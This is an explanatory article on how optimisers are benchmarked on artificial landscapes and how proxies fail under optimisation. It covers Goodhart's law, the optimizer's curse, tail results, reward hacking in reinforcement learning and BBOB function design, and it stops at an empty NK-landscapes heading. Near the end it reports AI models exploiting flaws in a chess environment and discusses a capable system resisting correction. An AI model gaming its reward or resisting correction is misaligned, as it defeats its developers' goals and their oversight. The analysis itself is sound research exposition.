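# Proxy failure and benchmark overfitting when optimisers are tested on artificial landscapes

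## What an optimiser test measures and where two proxies enter

Optimisation is the search for the best option among many, such as the wing shape with the least drag or the delivery route with the fewest kilometres. An optimiser is a procedure that searches by proposing candidate solutions and comparing how well they do. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, describes most optimisation as a variant of choosing a high-scoring option from a space of options, given a function that scores each one. That function is called the objective. Some fields maximise it and others minimise it, which is only a difference of sign. In test problems for optimisers, the goal is usually to find the minimum.

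Users can seldom tell from theory which optimiser will do well on a given practical problem, so researchers run tests. Evolutionary computation is the field that improves populations of candidate solutions by variation and selection. Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020) observe in *Benchmarking in Optimization* that nearly every publication in this field since the 1960s has come with a benchmarking study. Most such tests run on artificial landscapes. A landscape consists of the set of candidate solutions (the search space), the objective value of each candidate, and a definition of which candidates are neighbours. It is artificial when a formula or a generator defines it, so its optimum or statistical structure is known in advance.

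People build artificial landscapes because practical problems are hard to experiment on. Evaluating an industrial objective once may take a long simulation or a physical experiment, while a formula takes almost no time to compute and gives the same answer in every laboratory. *GLOBe* (2026), a software library for global optimisation, includes 19 formula-defined functions, most with known minima, and a generator whose random functions anyone can reproduce from a fixed seed. The most important advantage of artificial landscapes is a known best value, which practical problems often lack. Kononova, van Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking that Matters*, cite a poll in which practitioners submitted 45 real problems. For about 40% of them the range of objective values was unknown, and for about 20% nobody knew even one feasible solution. On such problems, a tester can find out that one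 optimiser beat another, but not how far both are from the best possible result.

### A small test with a known answer

Consider a function of two variables, which Naser, al-Bashiti and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of 315 Benchmark and Test Functions*, list under the name Aluffi-Pentini:

f(x, y) = 0.25x⁴ − 0.5x² + 0.1x + 0.5y²

Its landscape has two valleys side by side. The deeper one is lowest near (−1.05, 0), where f is about −0.352. This point is the global optimum, which has the best value anywhere. The shallower valley is lowest near (0.95, 0), where f is about −0.153. This point is a local optimum, which is better than all nearby points but not the best overall.

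A gradient-based optimiser uses the slope of the objective, which here is (x³ − x + 0.1, y). Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step against this slope. A black-box optimiser uses only the objective's values at the points it tries, which is usual when the objective is a simulation with no formula to differentiate.

Grid search and step search are two simple black-box optimisers, both working here in the square where x and y run from −2 to 2. Grid search evaluates the 25 points with whole-number coordinates, row by row along x, starting at (−2, −2). Step search starts at (2, 2) with a step of length 1. It tries a step down, then up, left and right, moves to the first point that improves on its current one, and starts the round again from there. When all four directions fail, it halves the step.

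Step search reaches (1, 0), where f is −0.15, on its sixth evaluation. A full step to the left from there gives 0, which is worse, and its later steps are too short to cross the ridge between the valleys. Grid search finds nothing better than 0.15 until its twelfth evaluation, at (−1, 0), where f is −0.35.

### Two ways to score the same runs

Because the minimum is known, a tester can compute the error of each run, meaning the gap between the best value found so far and the global minimum. There are then two basic scores. A fixed-budget score sets the evaluation budget, the number of times the optimiser may compute the objective, and reports the error at that point. A fixed-target score sets an error to reach and reports how many evaluations the optimiser needed. On the two runs above they give these results:

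| Score | Step search | Grid search | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error after 10 evaluations | 0.20 | 0.50 | Step search |
| Error after 25 evaluations | 0.20 | 0.002 | Grid search |
| Evaluations to reach error 0.3 | 6 | 12 | Step search |
| Evaluations to reach error 0.01 | never | 12 | Grid search |

A tester who allows ten evaluations will recommend step search, and one who asks for an error of 0.01 will recommend grid search. Changing the budget or the target also changes the winner, so a claim that one optimiser beat another is incomplete without the budget or target used.

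Researchers disagree about which score to prefer. Hansen, Auger and colleagues, from the team behind the widely used testing platform COCO (Comparing Continuous Optimizers), favour fixed targets. In *COCO: Performance Assessment* (2016), they argue that "twice as fast" has a plain meaning, whereas an error half as large does not, because nobody can say in general how much harder the smaller error is to reach. They also argue from invariance. Both optimisers in the example only compare values to see which is smaller, so replacing f with e^f would leave their paths unchanged. The fixed-target counts would also stay the same once the tester converted the target, but every fixed-budget error would change.

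Fixed targets have an awkward side, visible in the table's "never". COCO handles failed runs by simulated restarts. The software draws recorded runs on the same function at random until it draws a successful one, then adds up all the evaluations those runs spent. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the average number of failures before a success is (1 − p)/p, which gives

expected runtime = mean length of a successful run + ((1 − p)/p) × mean length of a failed run

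Suppose five runs in fifteen succeed after 200 evaluations on average, and the other ten stop after 1,000. The expected runtime is 200 + 2 × 1,000 = 2,200 evaluations. The method needs at least one success, and the result depends heavily on how soon the optimiser abandons a bad run. The method also assumes that a restarted run can end differently. Step search restarted from (2, 2) would fail the same way every time, but random starting points would give it a chance of reaching the deeper valley.

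Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues are more even-handed, noting that a fixed-budget score always exists because every real computation has a limited budget. The budget also affects which optimisers are suitable. Methods that fit a quick-to-evaluate model to the points already evaluated tend to suit small budgets, while evolution strategies, which sample new candidates around good earlier ones, become more competitive at medium and large budgets. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) stresses that the eventual budget is often unknown at the time of the test. A tester can then compare anytime performance, the whole curve of best-so-far values. Reducing that curve to a single number brings back the original difficulty, because the tester has to decide how to weigh early progress against late progress.

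### Where the proxies enter

A tester who uses any of these scores assumes that somebody wants a low value of f, and may also be tempted to assume that results on f are evidence about performance on other problems. Either assumption can fail while the other holds.

In practice, the function an optimiser works on is often a proxy objective, a stand-in for the intended goal. Suppose f is an engineer's cost model, and the engineer entered the small term 0.1x with the wrong sign. The true cost is then g(x, y) = 0.25x⁴ − 0.5x² − 0.1x + 0.5y². After 25 evaluations, grid search has the better answer under the model, (−1, 0), but its true cost is −0.15. Step search, stuck in the valley with the higher modelled cost, returns a point near (0.94, 0) with a true cost of about −0.34, so the optimiser that did better on the model produced the worse design. This happened even though the model was reasonable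 by ordinary standards, since f and g never differ by more than 0.4 on a square where f varies by more than 4.5. Demski and Garrabrant argue more generally that a target can correlate highly with what people want and still lead away from it under strong optimisation. Optimising a proxy past the point where the true objective stops improving is called over-optimisation.

The other proxy is the benchmark score, which stands in for performance on untested problems when researchers select optimisers. If we return to the original f, with no error in the cost model, and shift the whole landscape half a unit to the right, its shape does not change, but the deeper valley now lies between two columns of the grid. The best of the 25 grid points has an error of 0.19. Step search now crosses into the deeper valley and reaches an error of 0.002 on its sixteenth evaluation, so it wins under either a budget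 of 25 evaluations or a target error of 0.01. Grid search won earlier because a minimum happened to lie beside a whole-number point. Benchmark overfitting refers to gains like this, which come from particular features of the test and do not appear on other problems.

Researchers test optimisers on suites, which are fixed collections of problems, because results on one function are too little evidence for choosing an optimiser. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical suite as 20 to 100 functions with 5 to 15 instances of each. An instance is a transformed copy of a function, for example shifted or rotated. With up to 100 targets per instance, one optimiser can produce as many as 150,000 runtimes. Shifted copies remove the accident that favoured grid search, but they do not show whether the functions resemble anything outside the suite. An average over the suite treats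 each problem as about equally likely to arise, and Kononova and colleagues object that the best-known suite, BBOB, was never a sample of practical problems. Its designers chose functions to isolate particular difficulties. For example, they included a plain sphere largely for comparison with a stretched ellipsoid, and averaging the results on the two loses the information in that comparison.

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no optimiser beats another on average over all possible objective functions. Even with a better suite, any claim of superiority therefore applies only to some set of problems. Benchmarks can still be useful. Joseph Culberson, a computer scientist quoted by Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues, replied that problems of practical interest have compact descriptions and so cannot produce arbitrary landscapes. A suite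 can be a fair guide to a class of problems it resembles, but the resemblance has to be tested by experiment.

An imperfect guide becomes misleading when optimisers are selected by it. Competitions reward whichever optimiser scores highest. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues record the worry that this encourages overfitting, but grant that competitions also stimulate new ideas. Tuning goes further, because a researcher adjusts an optimiser's settings until the score improves. Learned optimisers automate the process by using a training procedure to fit their update rule or settings to a set of tasks. In a small example, *Learning How to Optimize Black-Box Functions With Extreme Limits* (2021) drew 43 problems at random from COCO's 2,160 noiseless ones to train the settings, and 157 to test the result. The separate test set guards against memorising the 43 training problems. But both sets came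 from the same suite of 24 functions, so success on the 157 is little evidence of success on a different kind of function. The same question arises on a far larger scale with VeLO, a learned optimiser for training neural networks.

### Goodhart's law

The general name for this trouble, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target money supply growth to control inflation, and each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this at a conference in Sydney that July. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings in 1976, traces the first reference to the law to his paper *Problems of Monetary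 Management*. Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...".

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes his law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited empirical observation. The best-known version now comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. She writes that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once people turn it into a target, which is broader and more absolute than Goodhart's wording. Optimiser tests give reason to prefer his more cautious "tend to", since some proxies remain reliable under considerable pressure. The useful questions are how much pressure they withstand and what makes them fail.

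The next section covers the mechanisms, which apply to both proxies. The section on measuring over-optimisation against a known true objective returns to the proxy objective. The benchmark score is the subject of the sections on how people build test landscapes, optimisers that exploit the position of the optimum, rankings that fail to carry over to practical problems, models that choose an optimiser, the two families of learned optimiser, and test designs that make overfitting harder.

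## Why pushing on a proxy can stop improving the goal

How far a proxy can be optimised before the goal stops improving depends on how the two differ. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimisation can break the link between them: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the paper's setting, a decision-maker wants states of the world with a high goal value G but can observe only a proxy value M, and so keeps the states where M passes some threshold. Raising the threshold means optimising harder. Higher values are better here, unlike in the cost examples above.

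### Four mechanisms

The regressional mechanism operates whenever the proxy equals the goal plus random error. Selecting for high M then selects partly for high G and partly for lucky error. A researcher who tries a hundred settings of an optimiser, with a few noisy runs each, will probably choose one that is both good and lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this mechanism as the most fundamental because it affects every inexact measure.

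In the extremal mechanism, optimisation leads to a region where the proxy and the goal no longer have their usual relationship. Suppose a design of size x is worth x − 0.1x³. An engineer tests only designs up to size 0.5, where the cubic term never exceeds 0.0125, and concludes that the value is x. An optimiser that uses this formula to search sizes up to 4 will choose 4, which is worth −2.4, whereas a size of about 1.8 would have been worth 1.2. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this kind of failure, where the formula is too simple, from a change of regime, where even a formula that is correct for the observed region stops applying outside it. Their example is the relationship between wind speed and height, which changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere. Demski and Garrabrant consider extremal failures harder to anticipate than regressional ones, because behaviour changes sharply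 as optimisation gets stronger.

In the causal mechanism, the optimiser acts on the world as well as selecting from it. A planner might optimise a wind farm's layout using wind speeds measured on the empty site. Each turbine alters the wind for the others, so the measurements become less accurate as turbines are built. The same mechanism applies to features that correlate with quality but do not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If long answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

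The adversarial mechanism requires a second party with goals of its own. For example, an entrant in an optimiser competition who knows that the test functions have their optimum at the centre of the search space may submit an optimiser that drifts towards the centre. Incentives can also create the conflict. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a story, which they treat as possibly legendary, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. The second party can work through any of the other three mechanisms, and several often operate together.

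### Random error and the optimiser's curse

The regressional case has an exact solution when G and the error are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. M is their sum, and because they have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any observed value of M. The expected value of G given M = m is therefore m/2.

Suppose a tester picks the candidate with the highest M out of 100. The largest of 100 standard normal values averages about 2.51, and M has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's M averages about 3.55. Its expected G is half that, about 1.77, compared with 0 for a random pick. A tester who could observe G directly would get an average of 2.51. With 10,000 candidates, the averages rise to 5.45 for the winner's M, 2.72 for its G, and 3.85 for the G of a candidate chosen directly on G. Harder selection makes M overstate the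 winner's G by more, but it always improves the expected G.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and recommends the highest. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen alternative is worse than its estimate on average, because an overestimated alternative is more likely to come first. With three equally good alternatives and standard normal errors, the average shortfall is 0.85. The shortfall is smaller when the true values differ. When they lie one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, according to *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixes a simulation error that had produced the original figure of 0.22.

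Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which the analyst shrinks each estimate towards the value that seemed likely before the analysis, and shrinks noisier estimates more. In the example with 100 candidates this means halving every score, after which the winner's score no longer overstates its true value on average. But halving leaves the order unchanged, so the same candidate wins and still falls about 0.7 short of the best available. *Valuing Winners* (2026) treats the overestimate and the shortfall as separate problems and shows that the best correction depends on which of them the decision-maker cares about. Shrinking does improve the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. If G is standard normal, an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to 0.75, while an estimate of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.5 shrinks only to 1, so the second candidate is the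 better choice.

The curse also affects benchmark scores. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates it to overfitting: a decision chosen to minimise average loss on a sample of data will usually have a lower average loss on that sample than its true expected loss. A researcher who tunes an optimiser can correct for this by rerunning the best-scoring configuration on fresh instances from the same suite, which gives an unbiased estimate of its performance on that suite.

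Demski and Garrabrant call the regressional case the easiest to beat because Bayesian reasoning handles it. That reasoning requires a fair idea of how the errors are distributed, especially how often very large ones occur.

### Why rare large errors matter

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the effect of optimising a proxy depends on the distribution of its error. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and assume that ξ is independent of G in all but one of their theorems. They select the top fraction α of candidates by M, compute the correlation between M and G among those candidates, and let α shrink towards zero. They call the result a weak Goodhart's law if the correlation approaches zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and a strong Goodhart's law if the correlation becomes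 negative, which makes further optimisation harmful.

When both G and ξ are normal, the correlation approaches zero very slowly. In the example above, it is 0.71 across all candidates, 0.30 in the top 1% and 0.22 in the top 0.01%. The expected goal value keeps rising, so "useless" is too harsh a word here.

Other distributions give different results. Suppose goal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution with mean 0.1. The chance that the error exceeds a given size falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 0.1 added to that size. A candidate with a goal value of 1 needs a smaller error to pass a threshold than a candidate with a goal value of 0, and for any threshold above 1 it is about 22,000 times as likely to pass. Raising the threshold further does not change this ratio, so the expected goal value of the candidates that pass levels off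 at 0.90.

Under a power law, large errors are much more common. Suppose errors are never below 0.1 and exceed any larger value x with probability (0.1/x)^2.5. A candidate worth 1 is then 5.7 times as likely as a candidate worth 0 to pass a threshold of 2, but only 1.3 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10. At extreme thresholds, almost every candidate that passes does so because of a huge error, and its goal value hardly affects its chance of passing.

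| Share of candidates kept | Expected goal, exponential error | Expected goal, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 730 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 88,000 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Across all candidates, the two proxies correlate with the goal at 0.94 and 0.89, so a tester would have had little warning. The strong law holds in the power-law column. Survivors with a low goal value needed larger errors to pass the threshold, and under a power law, larger errors also exceed it by more, so the highest proxy values among the survivors tend to belong to the worse candidates.

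El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw from such cases the rule of thumb that, when the proxy and the goal have a correlation of ρ, keeping a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. For ρ = 0.9, this means keeping at least the top 49%, and keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is best read as a rough warning. In the power-law example, following it would mean stopping at the top 52%, where the expected goal is about 0.73, although keeping only the top 10% raises it to 0.90.

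The goal's distribution also matters. When both the goal and the error follow power laws and large goal values are more common than large errors, the correlation between M and the goal approaches 1 at the extremes. When large errors are more common, the correlation eventually turns negative, but this can take very strong selection. In one case El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed, where the error's standard deviation was 1/256 of the goal's, the correlation turned negative only when they kept about one candidate in four million.

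El-Mhamdi and Hoang's last theorem drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal value. If worse candidates are more prone to extreme errors, the expected goal value can fall without limit as selection gets stronger, even though the average error is zero at every goal value. A small simulation suggests how such a link could arise. It models a recommendation system that shifts its user's tastes, and a satisfaction measure that underestimates the shift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure correlated with true satisfaction at 0.8, but the version with the highest measured score had a true score of 986, against 56,539 for the best version.

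### Dropping independence

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine two kinds of dependence in detail. In the first, G and ξ are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. If a is larger than b, the expected goal value among candidates with M above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

Setting a = b = 1 and c = 0 gives m/2 again. The correlation between M and G still falls to zero, but the goal rises without limit, a combination Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign. The fraction in the formula is positive whenever M and G correlate positively across all candidates, so with normal distributions, pushing on such a proxy keeps improving the goal.

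In the second case, G follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and ξ tends to be largest where G is smallest. Selecting for high M now mostly selects for high ξ, and therefore for low G. If η is the smallest possible error and b now stands for how quickly large errors become rare, the expected goal value at a high threshold m is about (η/m)^(b−1). At a threshold of ten times η, this is 1/100 for b = 3 and 1/1,000 for b = 4. Contrary to what the independent case would suggest, rarer large errors make the outcome worse here, because the rarer large errors are, the more strongly one indicates a low goal value.

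The two papers use the same terms differently. In the 2024 paper, the strong law means a negative correlation among the selected candidates. In the 2025 paper's formal definition, it means that the expected goal falls to its minimum, while the weak law means that the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum. Majka and El-Mhamdi also slip on the sign of the error, introducing it with G = M + ξ but deriving their results from M = G + ξ, the earlier paper's convention. The results make sense only under the second equation, because under the first a large positive ξ would mean that the proxy understates the goal.

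| Case | Expected goal as selection gets stronger | 2024 term | Under the 2025 definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, independent normal error | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Even goal, exponential error | Levels off below the maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Even goal, power-law error | Rises, then returns to the unselected average | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential goal, largest errors where the goal is lowest | Falls to the minimum | Not covered | Strong |

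### Why true reward can rise and then fall

All of these results treat optimisation as picking from a pool of candidates. Many optimisers instead improve one solution step by step, and for these a proxy can become harmful even without rare, enormous errors. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain how this happens in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The program's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts these probabilities to increase the expected reward.

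A single state with three actions is enough to show the effect. Let the true rewards of actions A, B and C be 0, 3 and 1, and let the proxy rewards be 0, 3 and 4, so that the proxy is wrong only about C. A policy that picks all three equally often has an expected true reward of 1.33. The fastest way to increase the proxy reward is to pick A less often and B and C more often, with C increasing the most. By the time A is gone, the policy picks B with probability 3/7 and C with probability 4/7, and the true reward has risen to 1.86 because A was the worst action under both rewards. The proxy reward can then increase only if C replaces B, which lowers the true reward to 1 because the two rewards rank B and C in opposite orders.

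Karwowski and colleagues show that the same geometry holds for any problem with finitely many states and actions. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is a linear function of these frequencies. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the proxy and the true reward each correspond to a direction in it. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving along the proxy's direction through the interior increases both. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn to follow it, and moving in the new direction may lower the true reward. The same can happen at each further face.

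To find out how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, so the decline was neither rare nor inevitable in these environments. That share depends on the environments and rewards they chose, so it can't be used as an estimate for practical systems.

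The geometry also yields a rule for stopping early. Suppose the tester knows that the true reward's direction lies within some angle θ of the proxy's. As long as the path's own direction is less than 90 − θ degrees from the proxy's, every true reward within that range is still rising. The rule stops at the first step where this fails. In terms of reward, it stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. (The published pseudocode has this inequality reversed, while the theorem has it the right way round.)

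In the three-action example, the last stretch from B to C runs at 76 degrees to the proxy, so the rule allows it only if θ is below 14 degrees. The true reward is about 55 degrees from the proxy, so a tester with a correct bound on that angle would stop at the mixture worth 1.86. This is more than the 1 from full optimisation but much less than the 3 from always choosing B.

If θ is a valid bound, the rule guarantees that the true reward never falls during optimisation. If the proxy gain per unit of distance also keeps shrinking, as it does when the optimiser always climbs in the steepest direction, the stopping point has the best worst-case true reward on the path. In the experiments the rule prevented every decline. But it stops as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if most would keep rising, and on average this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.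 If θ is too small, the policy can end up as bad as one trained with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, which again requires some access to the goal.

### Proxies that can never mislead

A tester might prefer a proxy that needs no stopping rule because improving it can never reduce the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigate when such proxies exist. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the functions rank some pair of those policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. Ties are allowed, so two functions can be unhackable even if one ranks two policies equally and the other ranks one above the other.

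Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms under the proxy but lower under the true reward. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. It becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing otherwise earns 0.5 under both rewards, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward.

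Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general for problems with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current step. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set (roughly, a policy together with all policies whose action probabilities differ slightly from it). On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if one is constant across the policies or both rank all the policies identically. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but doubling every reward, for example, is also safe because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because those sets also contain open sets. But if the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

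The theorem rules out a guarantee of improvement but does not predict failure. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank just two policies in opposite orders, even if no training run would ever reach those policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that in many realistic cases a proxy differs enormously from the true reward in some states, so definitions of an unhackable proxy do not apply. It proposes a different test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy's. The three-action example meets this test if the reference policy picks all actions equally often. The two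 rewards then correlate at 0.58, and optimisation lowers the true reward from 1.33 to 1.

### Does Goodhart's law call for a limit on optimisation?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the tail results to argue for a "principled limit" on optimising general-purpose AI (systems built to handle a wide range of tasks). They argue that a trained model never fully satisfies its training objective, because data, computing power and the model's capacity are finite. The objective also never fully captures what the developers want, so some gap between proxy and goal is certain.

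Both points are hard to deny, but together they establish little, because the normal example also has a gap between proxy and goal, and there optimisation never stops helping. The argument depends on a further claim by Maier and colleagues, that avoiding the strong law requires large errors to be rarer than large goal values. Nobody can check this condition for a general-purpose system, because nobody can write its goal down as a formula. They also think the condition is unlikely to hold, since errors can grow in any of the many respects that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They conclude that the strong law is a "plausible default" and that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation becomes harmful.

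The step from unknown errors to probably harmful ones is open to question. The theorems cover a handful of distributions, mostly with independent errors and under ever more extreme selection. In the independent power-law example, over-optimisation loses the gains but does not push the goal below its starting average. Worse outcomes require errors that concentrate on bad candidates. That may well happen, as the recommendation example suggests, but showing it for a particular system requires evidence from that system. Errors may also be bounded. If M and G never differ by more than d, the candidate with the highest M is at most 2d worse than the best one, however hard anyone optimises. Maier and colleagues cite real failures, including AI models that exploited flaws in a chess environment when they could not beat a strong opponent fairly. Those cases show that systems exploit proxies, but not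 that the damage keeps growing with optimisation.

People can still observe the goal without a formula for it, because they can judge samples of a system's behaviour without being able to define good behaviour. Developers can then stop or change the proxy when those judgements get worse. Maier and colleagues reply that a capable system might resist correction, so developers who wait for signs of decline would be too late. This reply assumes instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all benefit from staying in operation and gaining resources. Maier and colleagues note that some authors dispute this idea. Without this assumption, their argument supports careful monitoring more than a limit set in advance.

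It is also hard to decide where to limit optimisation. Without knowing the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, nobody can tell whether a given limit comes before or after it. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity, but they give no threshold for either. Karwowski and colleagues derive a threshold, but they need a bound on how far the proxy is from the true reward to do so. Maier and colleagues hold that such knowledge is unavailable for general-purpose systems. If they are right, their case for caution is stronger, but nobody can guarantee that the limit they propose would stop optimisation before it becomes harmful.

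## How a test landscape with known structure is built

The Aluffi-Pentini function has two variables, and school calculus is enough to find its minimum. Serious tests need landscapes with more variables and with difficulties chosen in advance. Three well-known constructions provide these. The builders of BBOB know the best value of every function they generate. NK landscapes come from a random generator with known average properties, but the best solution of a particular landscape is usually unknown. Ehrlich functions imitate protein design and have a guaranteed solution.

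### How BBOB builds a function

The builder of a BBOB function starts with a simple raw function, usually one with its minimum at zero, and then changes the coordinates in which an optimiser sees it. Hansen and colleagues give the general form:

f(x) = f_raw(z) + f_opt, where z = T(x − x_opt)

Here x_opt is the position of the minimum and f_opt is its value. Subtracting x_opt shifts the landscape, and T stands for each function's own mix of rotations, stretches and distortions. In *Function definitions*, Finck, Hansen and colleagues (2009) draw f_opt at random, with about half of its values between −100 and 100, so an optimiser cannot rely on the best value being zero. For most functions they also draw x_opt at random, from the inner part of a search box that runs from −5 to 5 in every variable.

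The builder distorts the coordinates in two ways. One distortion shifts each coordinate by a varying amount, up to about 10%, which adds small irregularities to an otherwise smooth formula. The other alters only positive coordinates, because a symmetrical landscape might favour optimisers that sample symmetrically around their current position. Neither distortion moves the zero point, so the minimum stays where the builder put it.

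One example is a two-variable ellipsoid with raw function z₁² + 1,000,000 z₂², its minimum at (1, −2), a 45-degree rotation, f_opt = 50 and no distortion. The points (2, −1) and (0, −1) are equally far from the minimum. The first lies along the shallow direction, where z is (√2, 0), and has the value 52. The second lies along the steep direction, where z is (0, √2), and has the value 2,000,050. The optimiser receives only these two values, but the tester knows f_opt and can subtract it to get errors of 2 and 2,000,000.

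The factor of a million is the function's conditioning, the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest. A function with a high ratio is called ill-conditioned. Finck and colleagues consider a conditioning of a million realistic, and have encountered real-world optimisation problems where it was ten billion.

The 24 functions fall into five groups:

| Group | Functions | An example and its difficulty |
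|---|---|---|
| Separable | f1–f5 | Sphere: a round bowl, probably the easiest case |
| Low or moderate conditioning | f6–f9 | Rosenbrock: a long valley that keeps bending |
| High conditioning, one valley | f10–f14 | Sharp ridge: the slope points at the ridge, not along it |
| Many valleys, adequate global structure | f15–f19 | Rastrigin: about 10^D local optima in D variables, on an overall bowl |
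| Many valleys, weak global structure | f20–f24 | Gallagher: 101 peaks with unrelated positions and heights |

A separable function is one that an optimiser can minimise one variable at a time. Global structure is the overall trend that leads from poorer local optima towards better ones. This trend can also lead an optimiser away from the global optimum. The last function, f24, has two broad funnels, and the one without the global optimum takes up about 70% of the search box.

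The formulas are exact, but verbal labels such as "adequate global structure" depend on expert judgement. In *Towards Exploratory Landscape Analysis for Large-scale Optimization*, Tanabe (2021) corrected several labels from an earlier expert table, including those for the separability of three functions.

### Pairs of functions

For most functions, Finck and colleagues list a question that testing on the function can help answer, and many of these questions require a second function for comparison. If an optimiser is fast on the sphere and slow on the separable ellipsoid, the likely cause is ill-conditioning, because the ellipsoid is a stretched sphere. The comparison is imperfect because the ellipsoid also has the small wobble, which the sphere lacks. Functions f17 and f18 give a cleaner comparison because they share a formula and differ only in their stretch factor, which is 10 for f17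 and 1,000 for f18.

Another pair is the ellipsoid without rotation (f2) and with it (f10). An optimiser that minimises perfectly along one axis at a time finishes the unrotated two-variable ellipsoid in two searches. After a rotation of 45 degrees, each search shortens the remaining distance by only about two parts in a million, so halving the distance takes about 350,000 searches. Because the rotation changes neither the conditioning nor the best value, a tester who sees such a gap knows that the optimiser was relying on separability.

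Some pairs of test functions differ in more than one property. The two Gallagher functions, f21 and f22, are meant to show the effect of higher conditioning, but f22 also has 21 peaks instead of 101. A difference in results could come from either change.

Rotation takes a lot of computation in high dimensions because a full rotation matrix for 640 variables has 409,600 entries. For their large-scale suite, Hansen and colleagues rotate blocks of at most 40 variables and shuffle the order of the variables before and after the rotation. At 640 variables, the blocks have 25,600 entries in total, and the transformation still leaves the conditioning of an ellipsoid unchanged.

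### Whether instances are the same problem

Random shifts and rotations can turn one function into any number of instances. Hansen and colleagues treat these instances as random repetitions that average away irrelevant details, such as the absolute position of the optimum. COCO's simulated restarts depend on this view, because they combine runs from different instances into one expected runtime.

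Long, Vermetten and colleagues (2022), in *BBOB Instance Analysis*, compared 500 instances of each function. They sampled points from every instance and computed 65 numerical features, such as how well a straight-line or quadratic model fits the values. Many features differed between instances, even for the sphere, where the only change to the search space is a shift. The search box explains much of this. Shifted spheres have the same shape on an unbounded plane, but the box contains a different part of each. In two variables, a sphere centred in the box rises to 50 at the corners, while one centred at (4, 4) rises to 162 at the far corner.

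Long and colleagues also ran eight optimisers 50 times on every five-variable instance. Random search performed the same across instances. SPSA, which estimates a slope by perturbing all variables at once, varied across instances even on the sphere. A variant of CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts to a landscape's stretch and orientation, also varied on the bent cigar, a narrow curved ridge. Long and colleagues suggest that the box is again responsible, since BBOB's builders defined the functions without boundaries and these optimisers treated the box as a limit. The first five instances, which many studies use, were no less typical than the rest. Shifting and rotating preserved the functions' broad properties, but the results are a reason to use several instances and to report how an optimiser handled the boundary.

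### NK landscapes

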